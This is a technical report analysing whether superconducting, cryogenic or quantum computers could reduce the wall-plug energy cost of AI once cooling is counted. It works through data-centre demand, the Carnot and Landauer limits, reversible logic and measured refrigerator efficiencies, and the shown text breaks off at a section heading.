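# Whether superconducting, cryogenic or quantum computers could cut the energy cost of AI once cooling is counted

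## Energy limits on AI and how to count the cost of cooling

Cryogenic computing means running processors or memory far below room temperature, in liquid nitrogen, liquid helium or a closed refrigerator that gets equally cold. Ordinary silicon transistors waste less energy in the cold, and some metals become superconductors, which carry a steady current with no resistance. Engineers have built experimental cryogenic computers since the 1950s. AI developers have a new reason to be interested in them because they now have trouble getting enough electricity, and a computer that did the same work with less power would let them do more with the supply they have.

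The refrigerator that cools a cryogenic computer also uses electricity. A chip that uses a thousandth of the energy of a room-temperature chip may therefore save a lot of energy or none, depending on how cold it has to be and how much of the machine around it stays warm. The quantity to compare is wall-plug energy, which is all the electricity a complete system draws for a task, including refrigeration, memory, control and input/output. The comparison is always with CMOS, the silicon transistor technology used in today's processors, memories and AI accelerators.

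### Two ceilings

The amount of AI computing a site can do each second is the electric power it can obtain multiplied by the computing it gets from each joule (one watt for one second). Power and computing per joule are limited for quite different reasons.

According to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, which works out to an average draw of 55 gigawatts. Their consumption grew by 17% that year, and that of AI-focused sites grew by 50%. At the time, the agency projected 950 TWh for 2030. Its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 puts the figure at about 1,000 TWh, according to Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026). This figure comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, as Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030,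 IEA warns* (2026) notes, so it is a projection under governments' stated policies, not a limit on what developers would like to use.

If developers built all the planned data centres, those in some of the main growth markets would together need more power than the whole present peak demand there. Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, gives this finding from the *Outlook* and another, that fewer than 100 large AI projects account for 50 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of the United Kingdom. The UN's economic commission for Europe warned that in many regions data centres go up much faster than the grids needed to supply them, according to Global Issues' *AI datacentres pose growing threat to electricity systems worldwide* (2026). Some American developers are turning to gas generators on site, but the IEA calculates that to run reliably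 they must build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than they need, and gas turbines are in short supply.

Part of this limit may ease without any new kind of computer. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting for grid connections worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, including renewable plants, storage and large loads such as data centres. The agency thinks that better use of existing lines and more flexible connection rules could bring in up to 1,600 gigawatts of them in the near term. AI also faces a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. The IEA expects this shortage to last at least through the end of 2027, and a more energy-efficient processor would not relieve it.

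### Work per joule

The current yardstick for the other ceiling is NVIDIA's Rubin, a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI computing. It is in full production, according to Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA*. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives the maker's specifications for one GPU as 50 petaflops, or 5 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations a second, for inference (running a finished model) and 35 petaflops for training, both with four-bit numbers. If the GPU draws 2 kilowatts at full load, a round figure assumed here, each inference operation uses 2,000 ÷ (5 × 10¹⁶) = 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, or 40 femtojoules, and each training operation about 57. The inference figure is still roughly ten million times the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing a single bit can release at room temperature.

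Peak figures like these overstate the chip's efficiency in practice, because real programs rarely keep every arithmetic unit busy and the 2 kilowatts exclude the host processors and most of the network. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers also takes far less circuitry than multiplying two 16-bit ones, so any comparison between a superconducting prototype and a GPU should state the precision. Rated power, on the other hand, can overstate energy use, since a hall full of GPUs need not draw its full rating all the time. NVIDIA says its power-management software lets an operator fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same power budget.

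The efficiency of AI chips has doubled roughly every two and a half to three years, according to the IEA's *What the data centre and AI boom could mean*, and a modern chip uses 99% less power than a 2008 model for the same calculations. These figures are roughly consistent, since a hundredfold gain is between six and seven doublings. Specific jobs can improve much faster. According to an NVIDIA datasheet, an eight-GPU Rubin system produces ten times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models process and generate) per megawatt as the equivalent previous-generation system on one particular model. Across the whole field, the IEA estimates that energy use per AI task is falling by a factor of ten or more a year. Chip improvements of 26% to 32% a year explain only a small part of that, so most of it must come from software, smaller number formats and better-designed models.

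If a cold computer takes ten years to develop and the chip trend holds, it will compete with CMOS that is ten to sixteen times as efficient as today's. The software gains matter less to this comparison, because many of them would carry over to any machine that runs the same programs.

None of this has reduced total demand. The IEA finds that reasoning models, video generation and agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query as simple text generation. People are also using them more. If a computer needed a tenth of the energy, operators would probably run more AI on the same grid connection rather than use a smaller one.

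Arithmetic also uses only part of the chip's energy. A model consists mostly of stored numbers, called weights, which the chip has to fetch from memory before it can multiply by them. Rubin's memory delivers 22 terabytes a second. If moving one bit out of memory takes 4 picojoules (4 × 10⁻¹² joules), a plausible figure for memory stacked beside the processor, then running the memory at full speed takes 22 × 10¹² × 8 × 4 × 10⁻¹² ≈ 700 watts, about a third of the assumed 2 kilowatts. The rest goes to arithmetic, data movement across the chip and between chips, and leakage.

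That split is an estimate from peak figures, and it varies greatly with the job. When a model writes an answer for one user, fetching each 4-bit weight takes 16 picojoules, while the one multiplication and one addition that use it take less than 0.1 picojoules together, so memory uses nearly all the energy. Operators reduce this share by serving many users at once, so that each fetched weight is used in many operations, and reuse is even higher in training. To keep both the memory and the arithmetic units of a Rubin fully busy, a program has to do about 2,300 operations on every byte it fetches. A technology that eliminated the energy used by arithmetic but left memory unchanged would therefore save a lot of energy in some AI work and hardly any in the rest.

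### The cold alternatives

Temperatures from here on are in kelvins (K), which count upward from absolute zero; room temperature is about 300 K.

Superconducting digital logic works near 4 K, the temperature of liquid helium. It replaces the transistor with the Josephson junction, which consists of two superconductors separated by a thin barrier. It is attractive because its switching energy, the energy a logic device dissipates each time it changes state, is very small.

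Conventional CMOS transistors can run at about 77 K, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen. In the presentation *Status and Outlook of Cryogenic Cooling for Compute* (2025), Joshi, a programme manager at DARPA, the American defence research agency, reports that cold CMOS has shown more than ten times the performance per unit of power, but that operating a complete system this way is expensive.

Both of these run ordinary programs. If someone built a large enough superconducting processor, it could carry out the same matrix multiplications as a GPU and give the same answers.

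A quantum computer could not replace a GPU in this way. It holds information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and it can be faster than an ordinary computer only on problems for which someone has found a suitable quantum algorithm. Many designs use superconducting qubits, which are least noisy at 0.010 to 0.035 K, according to Physics Today's *How much electricity does a quantum computer need?* (2026). Others hold single atoms with high-powered lasers, and some trapped-ion machines need both lasers and cooling. As of June 2026, quantum computers did not reliably solve useful, practical problems, according to the same article. Whether they could save energy on AI therefore depends first on finding suitable algorithms, and only then on how much energy the cooling uses.

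### The price of removing a watt

A cold chip gives off heat at low temperature, and a refrigerator has to pump all of that heat up to room temperature. Specific power, S, is the number of watts of electricity the refrigerator uses to remove one watt of heat at a given low temperature.

Thermodynamics sets a floor under S. Let the refrigerator take heat Q from a cold stage at temperature T<sub>c</sub>, consume work W, and release Q + W into surroundings at T<sub>h</sub>. By the second law, the entropy it releases, (Q + W)/T<sub>h</sub>, cannot be smaller than the entropy it takes in, Q/T<sub>c</sub>. Rearranging gives

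S = W/Q ≥ (T<sub>h</sub> − T<sub>c</sub>)/T<sub>c</sub>

This is the Carnot floor, after the French engineer Sadi Carnot. With surroundings at 300 K it comes to:

| Cold temperature | Technology | Lowest possible S |
|---|---|---|
| 77 K | CMOS in liquid nitrogen | 2.9 |
| 4.2 K | Superconducting logic | 70 |
| 0.02 K | Superconducting qubits | 15,000 |

Near absolute zero, each halving of the temperature roughly doubles the minimum energy needed to remove a given amount of heat. Real refrigerators use at least several times this minimum, and small ones use much more.

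A machine with parts at several temperatures has a different S for each. This matters most for wiring, because every cable that runs from room temperature to a cold chip conducts heat inward, whether or not the chip is computing. Joshi's slides treat this heat leak as a limit on the power left for computing. Designers try to catch the heat at an intermediate stage, where removing it takes less energy, before it reaches the coldest stage.

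### Net gain

Suppose a conventional system uses energy E for some task. In the cold design a share w of that energy, the warm share, stays at room temperature and costs wE as before. The cold part takes over the remaining (1 − w)E and does the same work with R times less, where R is the device-level reduction. It therefore uses (1 − w)E/R. But each joule the cold part uses costs 1 + S joules at the wall: the joule itself, and S more to pump it out as heat. The cold design as a whole draws wE + (1 − w)(1 + S)E/R. Dividing E by this gives the net gain, the factor by which wall-plug energy falls:

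G = 1/[w + (1 − w)(1 + S)/R]

If a superconducting processor has R = 10,000, its refrigerator has S = 300, and everything is cold (w = 0), then G = 10,000/301, or about 33. Cooling cuts the advantage by a factor of about 300, but what remains would still be very valuable. If a tenth of the original energy use stays warm, G drops to 1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0301) = 1/0.127, or about 8.

Most of that second denominator is the warm tenth, which improvements on the cold side cannot reduce. Replacing the refrigerator with a perfect one, at the Carnot floor of S = 70, raises G from 7.9 to only 9.4. If the cold chip used no energy at all, G would reach 10. In general, G cannot exceed 1/w. If a superconducting processor left its main memory at room temperature, and memory used about a third of the energy, as estimated above for a Rubin GPU, the net gain would be below 3 however efficient the logic was.

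The formula also gives a break-even condition, since G is above 1 only if R is larger than 1 + S. This condition doesn't depend on the warm share, w, which only limits how large G can be. With a perfect refrigerator, R must exceed about 4 at 77 K and about 71 at 4.2 K.

In *Considerations for neuromorphic supercomputing in semiconducting and superconducting optoelectronic hardware*, Primavera and Shainline (2021) compare two designs for brain-like computers that send signals as pulses of light. A superconducting detector can register a single photon, so about seven photons per pulse, or 0.9 attojoules (0.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules), are enough to get 99% of the pulses through. A room-temperature detector connected directly to a transistor needs about 5,000 photons, or 0.7 femtojoules, which is nearly 800 times as much energy. Primavera and Shainline then assume 1,000 watts of refrigeration for each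 watt released in the cold, a figure they call conservative. This raises the superconducting link's total to about 1 femtojoule, which cancels the whole saving. They still see a manufacturing benefit, because a weak light source is much easier to build into a chip than a strong one.

R must count all the heat that reaches the cold stage, including leaks through the wiring, or G comes out too high. G also applies only when both machines do the same operations. A quantum computer would use a different algorithm, so the only fair comparison is between the total electricity each machine draws to solve the same problem.

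The price of cooling can also be a poor measure of the electricity it uses. Joshi's slides compare a 5-megawatt data centre, which pays $4.4 million a year for power at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, with a machine in liquid nitrogen that does the same computing on 111 kilowatts, 45 times less. Removing that heat would boil away about 18 million kilograms of nitrogen a year, which at 25 cents a kilogram also costs $4.4 million, with no allowance for heat leaking in from the room. The nitrogen therefore costs as much as the electricity for a refrigerator with an S of 45, about fifteen times the Carnot floor. But its price also covers delivery and the supplier's other costs, so it is a poor guide to how much electricity a site with its own refrigerator would draw from the grid.

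Conventional data centres also use energy for cooling, and a fair comparison includes it. The industry measures this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy use of the whole facility divided by that of its computing equipment. Modern sites typically have a PUE between 1.1 and 1.8, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *AI set to drive doubling of electricity demand from data centres*. Each watt of computing therefore needs 0.1 to 0.8 watts of overhead, including lighting and power distribution, whereas each watt at 4 K needs hundreds. Adding this overhead to the conventional side of the worked example raises the all-cold G from 33 to between 37 and 60. In the version with a tenth left warm, the warm equipment also needs ordinary cooling, and G barely changes, reaching 8.0 at the low end of the PUE range and 8.7 at the high end.

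## What thermodynamics allows

Erasing information releases heat, and thermodynamics sets a minimum amount that is proportional to temperature. A computer at 4.2 K could therefore in principle erase a bit with about a seventieth of the energy needed at room temperature. But even an ideal refrigerator would use enough electricity removing that heat to cancel the saving.

### The cost of erasing a bit

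Most logic gates lose information. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), Landauer argued that every operation that loses information in this way must release heat on the order of kT, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.

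The exact figure comes from resetting one bit to 0. Before the reset the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is certainly 0, so its entropy has fallen by k ln 2. By the second law, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, which at temperature T means they absorb heat of at least

Q = kT ln 2

The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K and 4.0 × 10⁻²³ joules at 4.2 K. Reaching it would require the device to stay in equilibrium throughout the erasure, as *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) notes, so any erasure that finishes in a finite time uses more energy.

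Now add the refrigerator. At the Carnot floor, removing heat Q from a stage at T<sub>c</sub> takes work Q(T<sub>h</sub> − T<sub>c</sub>)/T<sub>c</sub>. With Q = kT<sub>c</sub> ln 2, that work is k(T<sub>h</sub> − T<sub>c</sub>) ln 2, and the total for erasing the bit is

kT<sub>c</sub> ln 2 + k(T<sub>h</sub> − T<sub>c</sub>) ln 2 = kT<sub>h</sub> ln 2

Once refrigeration is counted, the minimum energy for erasing a bit doesn't depend on how cold the computer is. At 4.2 K the minimum is 4.0 × 10⁻²³ joules, but an ideal refrigerator multiplies this by 300/4.2, which brings it back to the room-temperature limit of 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. With a real refrigerator that uses 300 joules of electricity for each joule dissipated at 4.2 K (S = 300), erasing the bit takes 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules at the wall, about four times the room-temperature limit.

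The physical reason is that a refrigerator can move the bit's entropy but can't destroy it, so the entropy still ends up in the room. The limit is therefore lower only where the surroundings themselves are cold. *Slysh haloes* (2026), a paper on how astronomers might detect cold computing by its waste heat, puts the distance at which niobium would superconduct without refrigeration at about 900 times the Earth's distance from the Sun.

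### Why a cold computer can still save energy

The Landauer limit accounts for very little of the energy that CMOS uses. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher, Forethought, labels a rough research note, estimates that an operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits. Even if a 4-bit operation erased as many, it would need a minimum of only 29 zeptojoules. A Rubin GPU uses about 40 femtojoules for one, 1.4 million times more. Nearly all of that excess comes from the way transistors and wires work, and a different device might avoid it.

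Most of the energy goes into charging and discharging wires and transistor inputs, which all act as capacitors. Charging a capacitance C to a voltage V through a switch turns ½CV² into heat, and the ½CV² stored on the capacitor also becomes heat when the circuit discharges it to ground. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, put the capacitance of on-chip wires at about 2 picofarads per centimetre and found that it barely changed in industry roadmaps between 2007 and 2022. At 0.7 volts, charging one millimetre of such wire turns about 50 femtojoules into heat, or 17 million times the Landauer limit.

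Leakage, the current that flows through switched-off transistors, wastes less energy than once seemed likely. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion transistors of an older flat design would leak 520 watts, but the finned transistors that replaced them leak tens of thousands of times less. They also cite a 2014 finding that leakage accounted for under 2% of a processor's energy use.

The formula for switching energy, CV², has no temperature term. Ordinary CMOS uses nearly the same energy at any temperature where it works, according to *Quantum Computer Control using Novel, Hybrid Semiconductor-Superconductor Electronics* (2019). Moving an unmodified chip to 4.2 K would therefore multiply its electricity use, including cooling, by about 71, even with a perfect refrigerator. Cooling can save energy only if it allows a lower voltage or a different kind of switch.

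At room temperature the supply voltage is hard to reduce, because changing a transistor's current tenfold takes at least 60 millivolts. If the voltage swing is too small, the transistor leaks when it should be off. Ho and colleagues cite a theoretical minimum supply of 36 millivolts, but also an argument that practical circuits need about 500 millivolts, with 200 to limit leakage and 300 to deliver enough current. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) reports that voltage reduction has effectively stopped, so each new generation of chips now saves switching energy mainly through smaller capacitances.

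Superconducting logic uses a different switch. *Zeptojoule Computing* (Blackburn, 2026) reports that one adiabatic version uses 0.58 zeptojoules per switch at 4 K in simulation, which would be about 41 zeptojoules after ideal refrigeration. The measurement so far shows only that the true energy per switch is below 5.8 femtojoules.

Cooling does not raise the maximum possible gain, however. A machine working at the Landauer limit at 4.2 K, with a perfect refrigerator and no warm parts, would have a net gain of 1.4 million times over Rubin's arithmetic, the same as a room-temperature machine at its own Landauer limit. The case for superconducting logic is that Josephson junctions may get closer to the limit than transistors ever will.

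### How much efficiency CMOS has left

That case weakens if transistors can still become much more efficient. In 2023 Ho and colleagues, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimated the maximum energy efficiency of CMOS for 4-bit arithmetic. They added the energy used by transistor switches (30 to 3,000 per operation, at 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules each) to the energy needed to charge the wires between those transistors. They drew values at random from the range for each quantity and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, or 0.21 femtojoules per operation. This was about 200 times better than NVIDIA's H100, the leading GPU of the time, with an uncertainty (one standard deviation) of a factor of five either way.

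The same estimate leaves room for about a 190-fold improvement on Rubin's 40 femtojoules. That is surprisingly little progress, because Ho and colleagues assumed when comparing the chips that the energy of a multiplication falls with the square of the number of bits. The H100 used about 0.7 picojoules for each 16-bit operation, 17 or 18 times as much as Rubin uses for a 4-bit one, but under that assumption the change from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of 16. If energy fell only in proportion to the number of bits, shorter numbers would explain a factor of four and better hardware roughly another four.

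Either way, much of the gain came from shorter number formats, which can't get much shorter. The National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025) records a workshop at which William Dally of NVIDIA likewise attributed the past decade's large gains to shorter numbers rather than smaller transistors. He called that source largely exhausted and thought smaller transistors were unlikely to help. He expected more from sparsity (skipping multiplications by zero) and tighter packaging, and said that next-generation technology would reach 100 trillion operations per second per watt, or 10 femtojoules per operation, which is four times better than Rubin's peak figure.

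Later estimates vary widely. Forethought adopts Epoch's factor of 200 and adds that technology approaching the Landauer limit could bring the total improvement to a factor of about a million. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a far more pessimistic estimate, with a CMOS floor of around 100 femtojoules per operation. It cites Ho and colleagues for this figure, but their central estimate is nearly 500 times lower, or about 30 times lower for 16-bit numbers. The figure also can't be right for the arithmetic that AI now uses, because Rubin's 4-bit operations already take less than 100 femtojoules.

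If CMOS kept doubling its efficiency every two and a half to three years, it would use up a factor of 190 in 19 to 23 years and match the 33-fold net gain of the all-cold example above in 13 to 15. Dally's remarks are a reason to expect slower progress. Ho and colleagues also left out wires outside the arithmetic unit. For memory, *Solid-state transcapacitor, a new gain element for logic, memory and interconnects* (2026) argues that access energy depends mostly on the wires in the package and memory chip, whose capacitance per unit length hardly changes as transistors shrink.

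### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to operations that lose information. Swapping two bits loses none, since a second swap restores them, so its minimum energy use is zero, as *Gigahertz Sub-Landauer Momentum Computing* (2022) notes. Engineers can build any computation from reversible steps if each gate keeps enough information about its inputs to be undone.

Landauer considered a machine that never deleted anything but dismissed it as a dead end because its records would soon fill the memory, according to Quanta Magazine (2025). His IBM colleague Charles Bennett solved this problem in *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973). Bennett's machine runs the calculation forward, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backward, which returns its working memory to a blank state without erasing it. The machine can undo the record step by step because the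 record follows from the input and the program. In *Information Is Physical* (1991), Landauer himself wrote that a computer has no unavoidable minimum energy use per step.

Real circuits come near this only if they run slowly. Instead of connecting a capacitor to a fixed voltage, an adiabatic circuit raises the supply voltage gradually over a time τ. The current is then CV/τ, and in a path of resistance R it produces heat

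(CV/τ)² × R × τ = (RC/τ) × CV²

Charging a gate's capacitance C to a voltage V through a resistance R, with a voltage ramp of duration τ much longer than RC, loses about 2RC/τ times the ½CV² that an ordinary gate loses. A ramp 20 times as long as RC therefore loses a tenth as much energy, and doubling the ramp time halves the loss. When the voltage ramps back down, the charge flows back into the supply.

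Reversible logic matters even when a circuit dissipates far more energy than the Landauer limit. *RENESIS* (Thornton, 2026), a paper on software that converts ordinary circuits into adiabatic ones, explains that charge can return to the supply only along a conducting path, which exists only if the circuit undoes the computation that put the charge there. A gate that erases a bit loses energy on the order of CV², about a million times kT ln 2.

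Slowing a circuit saves energy only up to a point, after which it wastes more. Thornton gives the energy per cycle as the ramp loss plus a fixed residue plus leakage power multiplied by τ. As τ increases, the ramp loss falls and the leakage loss rises, so the total is lowest when τ = √(RC × CV²/P<sub>leak</sub>).

Saving energy this way requires more hardware. Halving a chip's clock rate cuts its power to a quarter, because the chip does half as many operations and each takes half the energy. Two such chips match the original speed on half the power, as Earley of the reversible-computing start-up Vaire explained to FirstPrinciples. By the same rule, a tenfold saving takes ten times as many chips. AI work divides well among many chips, so the need for more of them is more a problem of money and materials than an obstacle in principle.

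Results so far are modest. In *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock*, Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial (2026) simulated adiabatic gates in a modern manufacturing process. The simplest gate used 5.2 times less energy than its CMOS equivalent at 100 megahertz, and the advantage shrank at higher speeds. A small multiplier used 4.9 times less energy and a comparator 2.1 times less. These comparisons assume that every CMOS gate switches in every cycle, but Ho and colleagues take a 10% switching rate as typical. An adiabatic gate charges and recovers in every cycle regardless, so at that rate a fivefold saving would become a loss. In hardware, a Vaire test chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip on the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Vaire told eeNews Europe that it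 had kept the logic on its first chip simple, with shift registers and adders (*Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy*).

DeBenedictis (2026) reports in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* that about a dozen programmes have made adiabatic CMOS test chips, but none has scaled up. He blames the inductors that store the returned energy between cycles. Łukowski and colleagues assumed inductors with a quality factor of 20, at which a resonator loses nearly a third of its stored energy in every cycle. DeBenedictis proposes superconducting inductors, which would have to be kept cold, and calculates that one layer of them would be enough for a small chip that controls qubits. A high-end AI accelerator would need hundreds of layers.

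### Why quantum computers still give off heat

Quantum gates are reversible, meaning that another gate can undo the change each one makes to its qubits. They therefore erase no information, and Landauer's principle sets no minimum on the energy they dissipate. The equipment that carries out the gates still dissipates energy, and setting qubits to a known state and measuring them are irreversible, as Santos, Nath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Energetics of Fault-Tolerant Spin-Qubit Quantum Computation*.

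Resetting a qubit takes at least as much energy as resetting an ordinary bit. *Quantum vs Classical Erasure* (Neuser, Xuereb and colleagues, 2026) proved that the minimum energy is the same for both, but found that a qubit is harder to reset in a limited time. An ordinary bit consists of many particles, such as the spins in a patch of a magnetic disk, and the majority determines its value. One quick push on all of them therefore gives a reliable 0 even if some fail to flip. A qubit has no such redundancy. In the paper's model, a fixed number of cooling steps can reset it only up to a maximum reliability, and the heat released grows without limit as the reset approaches that maximum.

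Error correction requires resets throughout a computation. Noise disturbs qubits, so a fault-tolerant machine stores each logical qubit in many physical ones and checks them in repeated rounds. In each round, extra qubits called ancillas interact with small groups of data qubits to record a parity check on each group. The machine measures the ancillas, uses the pattern of results, called the syndrome, to infer which error probably occurred, and corrects for it. This process moves the disorder that noise put into the data qubits to the ancillas and the syndrome record, and the machine has to erase both before reusing them.

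In *Energetic Costs of Subspace Quantum Error Correction*, Czartowski and Binder (2026) call this process an entropy pump. The minimum energy it requires is kT times the entropy of the record. A machine that stores and erases each check result separately needs more energy than one that keeps only a label for the error, because the results partly repeat each other. *A two reservoir model of quantum error correction* specifies that T is the temperature of the environment that receives the information. For a superconducting qubit, this may be 0.02 K, but counting the refrigerator's energy brings the minimum back up to the 300 K figure, as it does for an ordinary bit.

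### Floors and real machines

These limits can rule out some proposals. The break-even factor of 71, for example, rules out any logic at 4.2 K that cuts energy use by less than that factor. But the limits are of little use for predicting how much power a working machine will draw. Suppose a quantum computer has a million physical qubits, half of them ancillas, and measures each ancilla a million times a second. It produces at most 5 × 10¹¹ bits of syndrome a second, and erasing them takes at least about 1.4 nanowatts with ideal refrigeration. Santos and colleagues estimate that a machine with about that many qubits would draw around 100 kilowatts, about 70 trillion times that minimum.

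Czartowski and Binder exclude from their bound the energy used by gates, readout and the conventional computers that interpret the syndrome, because it depends on the hardware. In *Optimizing resource efficiencies for scalable full-stack quantum computers*, Fellous-Asiani, Chai and colleagues (2022) model the qubits together with the refrigerator, wiring and control electronics. They argue that qubit physics alone cannot determine how much power this equipment needs, and that an engineering account of the equipment alone cannot determine how much computing that power makes possible. Their results depend on figures for real equipment, starting with how much more energy refrigerators use than the Carnot minimum.

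## What refrigerators deliver in practice

The most efficient helium plants use about three and a half times the Carnot minimum. The small machines that cool most laboratory experiments to 4 K use 60 to 140 times the minimum. The table gives the specific power, S, of machines that cool to temperatures from 77 K down to 0.02 K. Each Carnot minimum assumes surroundings at 300 K.

| Refrigerator | Heat removed | S | Carnot floor | Share of Carnot efficiency |
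|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stirling coolers, average over a year's service | 1 kW each at 77 K | 20 | 2.9 | 14% |
| Neon turbine cooler, maker's rating | 5 kW at 77 K | 10 | 2.9 | 29% |
| Larger neon turbine cooler, factory test | 11 kW at 69 K | 15 | 3.3 | 22% |
| Helium plant at CERN | 18 kW at 4.5 K | 230 | 66 | 29% |
| Commercial helium unit, as quoted on a slide | 1 kW at about 4.2 K | 320 | 70 | 22% |
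| Helium plant at Karlsruhe, nominal | 2 kW at 4.4 K | 440 | 67 | 15% |
| Largest standard pulse tube | 5 W at 4.2 K | 5,000–5,400 | 70 | 1.3–1.4% |
| Small pulse tube | 0.5 W at 4.2 K | 9,000–10,000 | 70 | 0.7–0.8% |
| Dilution refrigerator | 25 µW at 0.02 K | about 1 billion | 15,000 | 0.0015% |

### Liquid-nitrogen temperatures

The year-long figure at 77 K comes from a superconducting power cable that ran in Yokohama's electricity grid from October 2012 to December 2013. Five Stirling refrigerators and a spare cooled it. *Turbo-Brayton Refrigerator of Yokohama HTS Cable Project* (Nakamura, 2017) reports that they removed an average of 0.05 watts of heat per watt of electricity, an S of 20. The operators had to vacuum-pump the machines every two weeks and replace parts every 8,000 hours. An overhaul restored about 200 watts of cooling to each unit, a fifth of its rating, so a new machine's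 performance is a poor guide to its average over a year.

The manufacturer, Mayekawa, then built a replacement that compresses and expands neon with turbines on magnetic bearings, which have no rubbing parts to wear out. Its rated S is 10. A larger Japanese machine of the same type did somewhat worse in factory tests, providing 11.2 kilowatts of cooling at 69 K with an S of 15, including the electricity for the control panel (Ozaki, Hirokawa and colleagues, 2019, *Practical development of a 10 kW class neon turbo-Brayton refrigerator*). According to Radebaugh's *Review of Refrigeration Methods* (2020), small coolers until recently reached only 3% to 10% of Carnot efficiency near 80 K, but can now reach 15% to 25%, which means an S between 11 and 18.

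A realistic S at 77 K is therefore 10 to 20, so cold CMOS has to cut energy use by a factor of 11 to 21 to break even. The price of the liquid nitrogen in Joshi's example was equivalent to an S of 45. A site with its own refrigerator would use less than half the electricity that an S of 45 would require.

### Pulse tubes at 4 K

Most small systems at 4 K use a pulse-tube cryocooler. A compressor at room temperature sends pulses of helium, about one a second, through a porous packing called a regenerator and into a tube. The gas expands and absorbs heat at the cold end, while the regenerator stores heat from the incoming gas and returns it to the outgoing gas. The cold end has no moving parts. Models for 4 K have two stages in series, and the first absorbs tens of watts at around 45 K.

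Published figures for the efficiency of pulse tube coolers disagree. *Enabling Technologies for Scalable Superconducting Quantum Computing* (Croot, Nowrouzi and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of about 1,500 watts of wall-plug power per watt of cooling at the coldest stage, and a power draw of 10 to 15 kilowatts per pulse tube. These figures imply 7 to 10 watts of cooling per tube. But the same paper budgets only 2 to 3 watts at about 4 K for a refrigerator with roughly two pulse tubes, and the largest 4 K model in Bluefors' *Pulse Tube Cryocoolers* removes 5 watts.

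Manufacturers' datasheets show that the true ratio is three to seven times worse than the 1:1500 Croot and colleagues give. Bluefors' *PT425 Pulse Tube Cryocooler* lists 2.7 watts of cooling at 4.2 K for 12 to 13 kilowatts of input power, depending on the mains frequency, so S is between 4,400 and 4,800. For the 5-watt PT450, Cryomech's *Cryocooler Specification Sheet* (2023) gives 25 to 27 kilowatts, or an S of 5,000 to 5,400. Smaller models generally do worse. Bluefors' datasheets imply an S of 5,700 to 6,250 for the 2-watt model (*PT420 Pulse Tube Cryocooler*), 7,900 to 8,400 for the 1-watt model (*PT410 Pulse Tube Cryocooler*), and 9,000 to 10,000 for the half-watt model (*PT405 Pulse Tube Cryocooler*).

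Part of the gap might come from how the electricity is divided between the refrigerator's two stages. The PT425 removes 2.7 watts at 4.2 K and can also remove 55 watts at 45 K. A perfect refrigerator would need 190 watts of electricity for the colder load and 312 for the warmer one. Assigning the colder stage only its 38% share of the electricity gives an S of 1,700 to 1,800, which is close to 1,500. However, Croot and colleagues don't define their ratio this way, and the refrigerator still uses electricity for the warmer stage even if the computer doesn't need 55 watts of cooling at 45 K.

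### Helium plants

Particle accelerators need far more cooling at these temperatures. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN has eight helium plants, each with a capacity equivalent to 18 kilowatts at 4.5 K. Claudet's *LHC Cryogenics design and operation* gives their S as 230, with an input of 4.2 megawatts per plant. Croot and colleagues quote a similar figure, 220, for plants that remove around 10 kilowatts of heat. A large helium plant therefore uses about a twentieth of the electricity that the best pulse tubes need for the same cooling.

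Plants between these extremes are standard products. Air Liquide advertises automatic machines that remove between 100 watts and 1 kilowatt of heat at 4.5 K (*HELIAL refrigerators*, 2026). In *Superconducting Digital Computing* (2021), Herr and Herr, who design superconducting processors at the Belgian research institute imec, base one proposed computer on a commercial Linde unit that draws 320 kilowatts of electricity to remove 1 kilowatt of heat.

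That figure looks low compared with a plant of similar size at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). According to KIT's *2kW (4.4 K) refrigerator*, the compressors draw 855 kilowatts while the plant removes 700 watts at 3.3 K and 400 watts at 4.4 K. This is nearly 780 watts for each watt removed at those two temperatures, although the plant also cools a 1-kilowatt load at 70 K and liquefies some helium. If it needs its full 880 kilowatts to deliver its nominal 2 kilowatts at 4.4 K, S is 440. An S of 320 is plausible for a newer machine of this size, but 440 is a safer assumption until someone measures the power such a machine draws.

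### Why large plants are more efficient

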